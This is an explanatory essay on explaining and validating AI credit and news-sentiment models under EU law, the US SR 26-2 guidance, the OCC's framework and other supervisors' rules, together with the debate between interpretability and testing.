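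In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in case C-203/22 that the explanation of an automated credit assessment must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that the person can tell which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it may help to tell people how much different data would have changed the result.

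A company cannot avoid the duty to explain a credit score merely by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025).

The duty to explain a score can also fall on a company that only supplies it to a bank. In the earlier SCHUFA case, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

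The European standard requires more than the American notice provides. "Length of residence" identifies a factor, but not how the lender used it or what applicants might dispute. Although a list of SHAP scores would identify the important data, most applicants would find it about as hard to interpret as a formula. A counterfactual like Wachter and colleagues' £45,000 income example fits the Court's suggestion much better, but the lender would still have to describe the procedure.

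A model's explanation of its own output might be easy to understand, but the Court's standard concerns the procedure that the company actually applied. If the explanation describes a different procedure, the applicant could dispute the wrong facts. Applicants cannot rerun the model to check the explanation, so a regulator or court may have to.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that build and use credit models. Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, except for systems that detect financial fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must document and test them, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output. Article 86 gives affected people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision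 and of the decision's main elements. The Act does not require lenders to use inherently interpretable models.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. The GDPR right to an explanation already applies.

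A news-sentiment index can fall under credit law if a lender uses it in loan decisions, though being produced by a model does not make it a credit score. Regulation B covers business loans as well as personal ones. If an American bank refused a company a loan because a language model had labelled the company's press coverage negative, the bank might have to disclose that coverage as one of its reasons. The European provisions discussed here protect natural persons, so the company itself could not rely on them.

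### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, the guidance American banks followed when checking their models for the next 15 years. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2.

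The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the main parts of validation but sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's version, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdraws the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

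A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that can take actions on their own, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". FinBERT would normally fall within the guidance because it is not generative, but a generative model prompted to answer with a label such as "negative" would not, even though the two were almost equally accurate in Bisharat and Hean's test. A simple classifier trained on a language model's internal state is harder to categorize, because it uses a generative model but not the text that model generates.

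The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the excluded tools remain subject to the general expectations for risk management. In April, the agencies also announced plans to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

The OCC then issued separate material for its examiners. *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), published on 4 November, takes its title from the US administration's new name for AI. The framework itself (OCC, 2026) is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and the uses it covers include credit decisions and market activities. It suggests basing controls on what could go wrong rather than on how sophisticated the model is. A simple program that can make payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

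The OCC's framework creates no new expectations for banks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework does not address unexplained loan refusals. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group demands independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation whenever a lender uses AI in an adverse decision.

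Regulation B already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whatever technology they use. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC acknowledges that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations and that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. Requiring audits therefore seems more important than adding another right to an explanation. A refused applicant has no practical way to check whether the stated reasons are the real ones, but an auditor with access to the model could test them on hundreds of applications.

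### Validating a news-sentiment model

Suppose a bank uses a prompted language model to label news about the companies it lends to, and its analysts first review the companies with a lot of negative news. The bank does not refuse anyone a loan on the basis of a label alone. SR 26-2 does not formally cover the model, but its principles are a sensible basis for checking the model, and the OCC's framework allows examiners to draw on them.

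The bank would first document the model's purpose, because a label used to choose which file an analyst opens first needs less scrutiny than one used to cut a company's credit limit automatically. The record should also include the exact model version, prompt and settings, the definition of "negative", and the uses the bank does not intend for the label. Otherwise another team might use the labels for trading without checking whether they are suitable.

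Good records do not make a model accurate. In *Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026), a language model answered 145 questions about company filings using several search methods, one of which recorded a full chain of sources for the evidence it selected. That method scored 0.515 for traceable citations, compared with about 0.46 for a keyword search, but the model answered only 10% to 12% of the questions correctly with any of the methods.

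The next step is to assess conceptual soundness, or whether the model's design and assumptions make sense. The agencies accept in SR 26-2 that, for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. The bank could compare its language model with FinBERT and a word list on its own articles, then have people read the cases where the labels differ. It could also change company names and dates to see whether these irrelevant details affect the labels.

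Buying the model from another company makes this harder. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect a bank to understand a supplier's model, including its design and development data, but recognise that suppliers may withhold some of this information. A bank that knows little about the training data can partly compensate by testing the model more thoroughly and limiting its use.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. The outcome is clear for a loan model, because the borrower repays or defaults. For a sentiment label, the bank must choose what to compare it with. Human labels show whether the model classifies articles as analysts do, while later downgrades and missed payments show whether its labels help identify companies in trouble. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second, perhaps because newspapers report the trouble too late.

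To avoid training leakage, the bank should use articles published after the model's release, but it may have to wait a long time for enough defaults. In the meantime, it could run the model alongside its existing process without letting the labels affect any decisions.

Monitoring continues after the model goes into use. Suppose its agreement with analysts falls from 90% to 85%. If the bank had labelled 300 articles before the fall and another 300 afterwards, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so the bank could easily mistake the fall for chance. With 1,000 articles in each sample, the standard error would be about 1.5 points. When the supplier updates the model, the bank can make a more sensitive comparison by running the new version on the same labelled articles, because only the model has changed. The bank would also need new articles to detect changes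 in the news.

Finally, the model needs what SR 26-2 calls "effective challenge". The reviewers must understand the model, be independent enough to criticise it, and have enough influence to get it changed. A second language model that agrees with the first cannot fill this role. When several departments use the same language model, the reviewers should also consider what would happen if it misread the same kind of news for all of them.

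### Other supervisors and the BIS

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, chose a broader scope than the American agencies. Its Guideline E-23, published in September 2025 and effective in May 2027, explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. A Canadian bank will therefore be unable to exclude a prompted sentiment classifier from its model risk rules just because the classifier is generative.

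*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for American state bank supervisors published questions, documents and risk tiers in September 2026 that examiners can use to inspect AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Many of these banks are small, so SR 26-2 would generally not be aimed at them even if it covered generative AI.

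*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), warns that methods for explaining AI can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that supervisors might accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. When a model helps determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit its use or set a minimum for the resulting capital requirement.

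This is a reasonable approach for a bank examiner, because limiting the damage from errors protects the bank even if nobody can explain a particular one. However, it does little for an applicant who was refused credit by mistake.

### Interpretable models or better testing

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that lenders and other institutions should avoid this problem by using models that people can follow directly, such as scorecards and short lists of rules. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) argues that an explanation that matched a black box on every input would be the same model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If the explanation is right 90% of the time, a person affected by a decision cannot know whether theirs is among the other 10%.

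Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. When many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them may be simple. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies that offer a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. This would at least show whether giving up transparency had improved accuracy.

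The evidence on loans gives this view some support. The language models that AlMarri and colleagues tested were less accurate than LightGBM on ordinary loan records, so there was little reason to accept their opacity. LightGBM is also hard to interpret, but a lender could compare it with a scorecard to see how much accuracy would be lost by using the scorecard instead. Golec and AlabdulJalil (2025) conclude in *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* that earlier surveys mostly covered interpretability superficially or left it out.

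Replacing a black box with an interpretable model can reduce accuracy much more for text than for structured data. The word list was far less accurate than the prompted model in Bisharat and Hean's test, although a logistic regression on word counts came close to the fine-tuned models on articles about policy uncertainty. These results do not refute Rudin's claim about accuracy, which mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as the fields of a loan application. But they suggest that a general rule against black boxes would be harder to justify for news labels than for loan decisions.

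In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defends testing as an alternative to explanation. He points out that doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Careful trials can justify such a treatment, while a convincing theory of how it works can be wrong. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan likewise argues that people often want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as avoiding discrimination, which they may be able to pursue more directly. For example, a bank could compare approval and error rates between groups without understanding every step of its model.

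Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need to ensure AI systems operate safely.

Testing is a good substitute for explanation when judging a model's general performance. If the news-sentiment model finds troubled companies more reliably than the alternatives, and the bank keeps checking it, an examiner may not need to know what caused each label. But a refused borrower did not choose the lender's model, and a mistake in the file may lead to another refusal elsewhere. An accurate reason for the refusal gives the borrower a chance to find that mistake.

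A lender can sometimes combine the two approaches by using a language model to extract facts from documents, such as whether a bank statement shows missed payments, and putting those facts into an interpretable scorecard. The language model would remain a black box, but the lender could test its accuracy against the documents, and the notice could give the missed payments as a reason. An applicant who had paid on time could then dispute the missed payments without knowing why the language model made the error.
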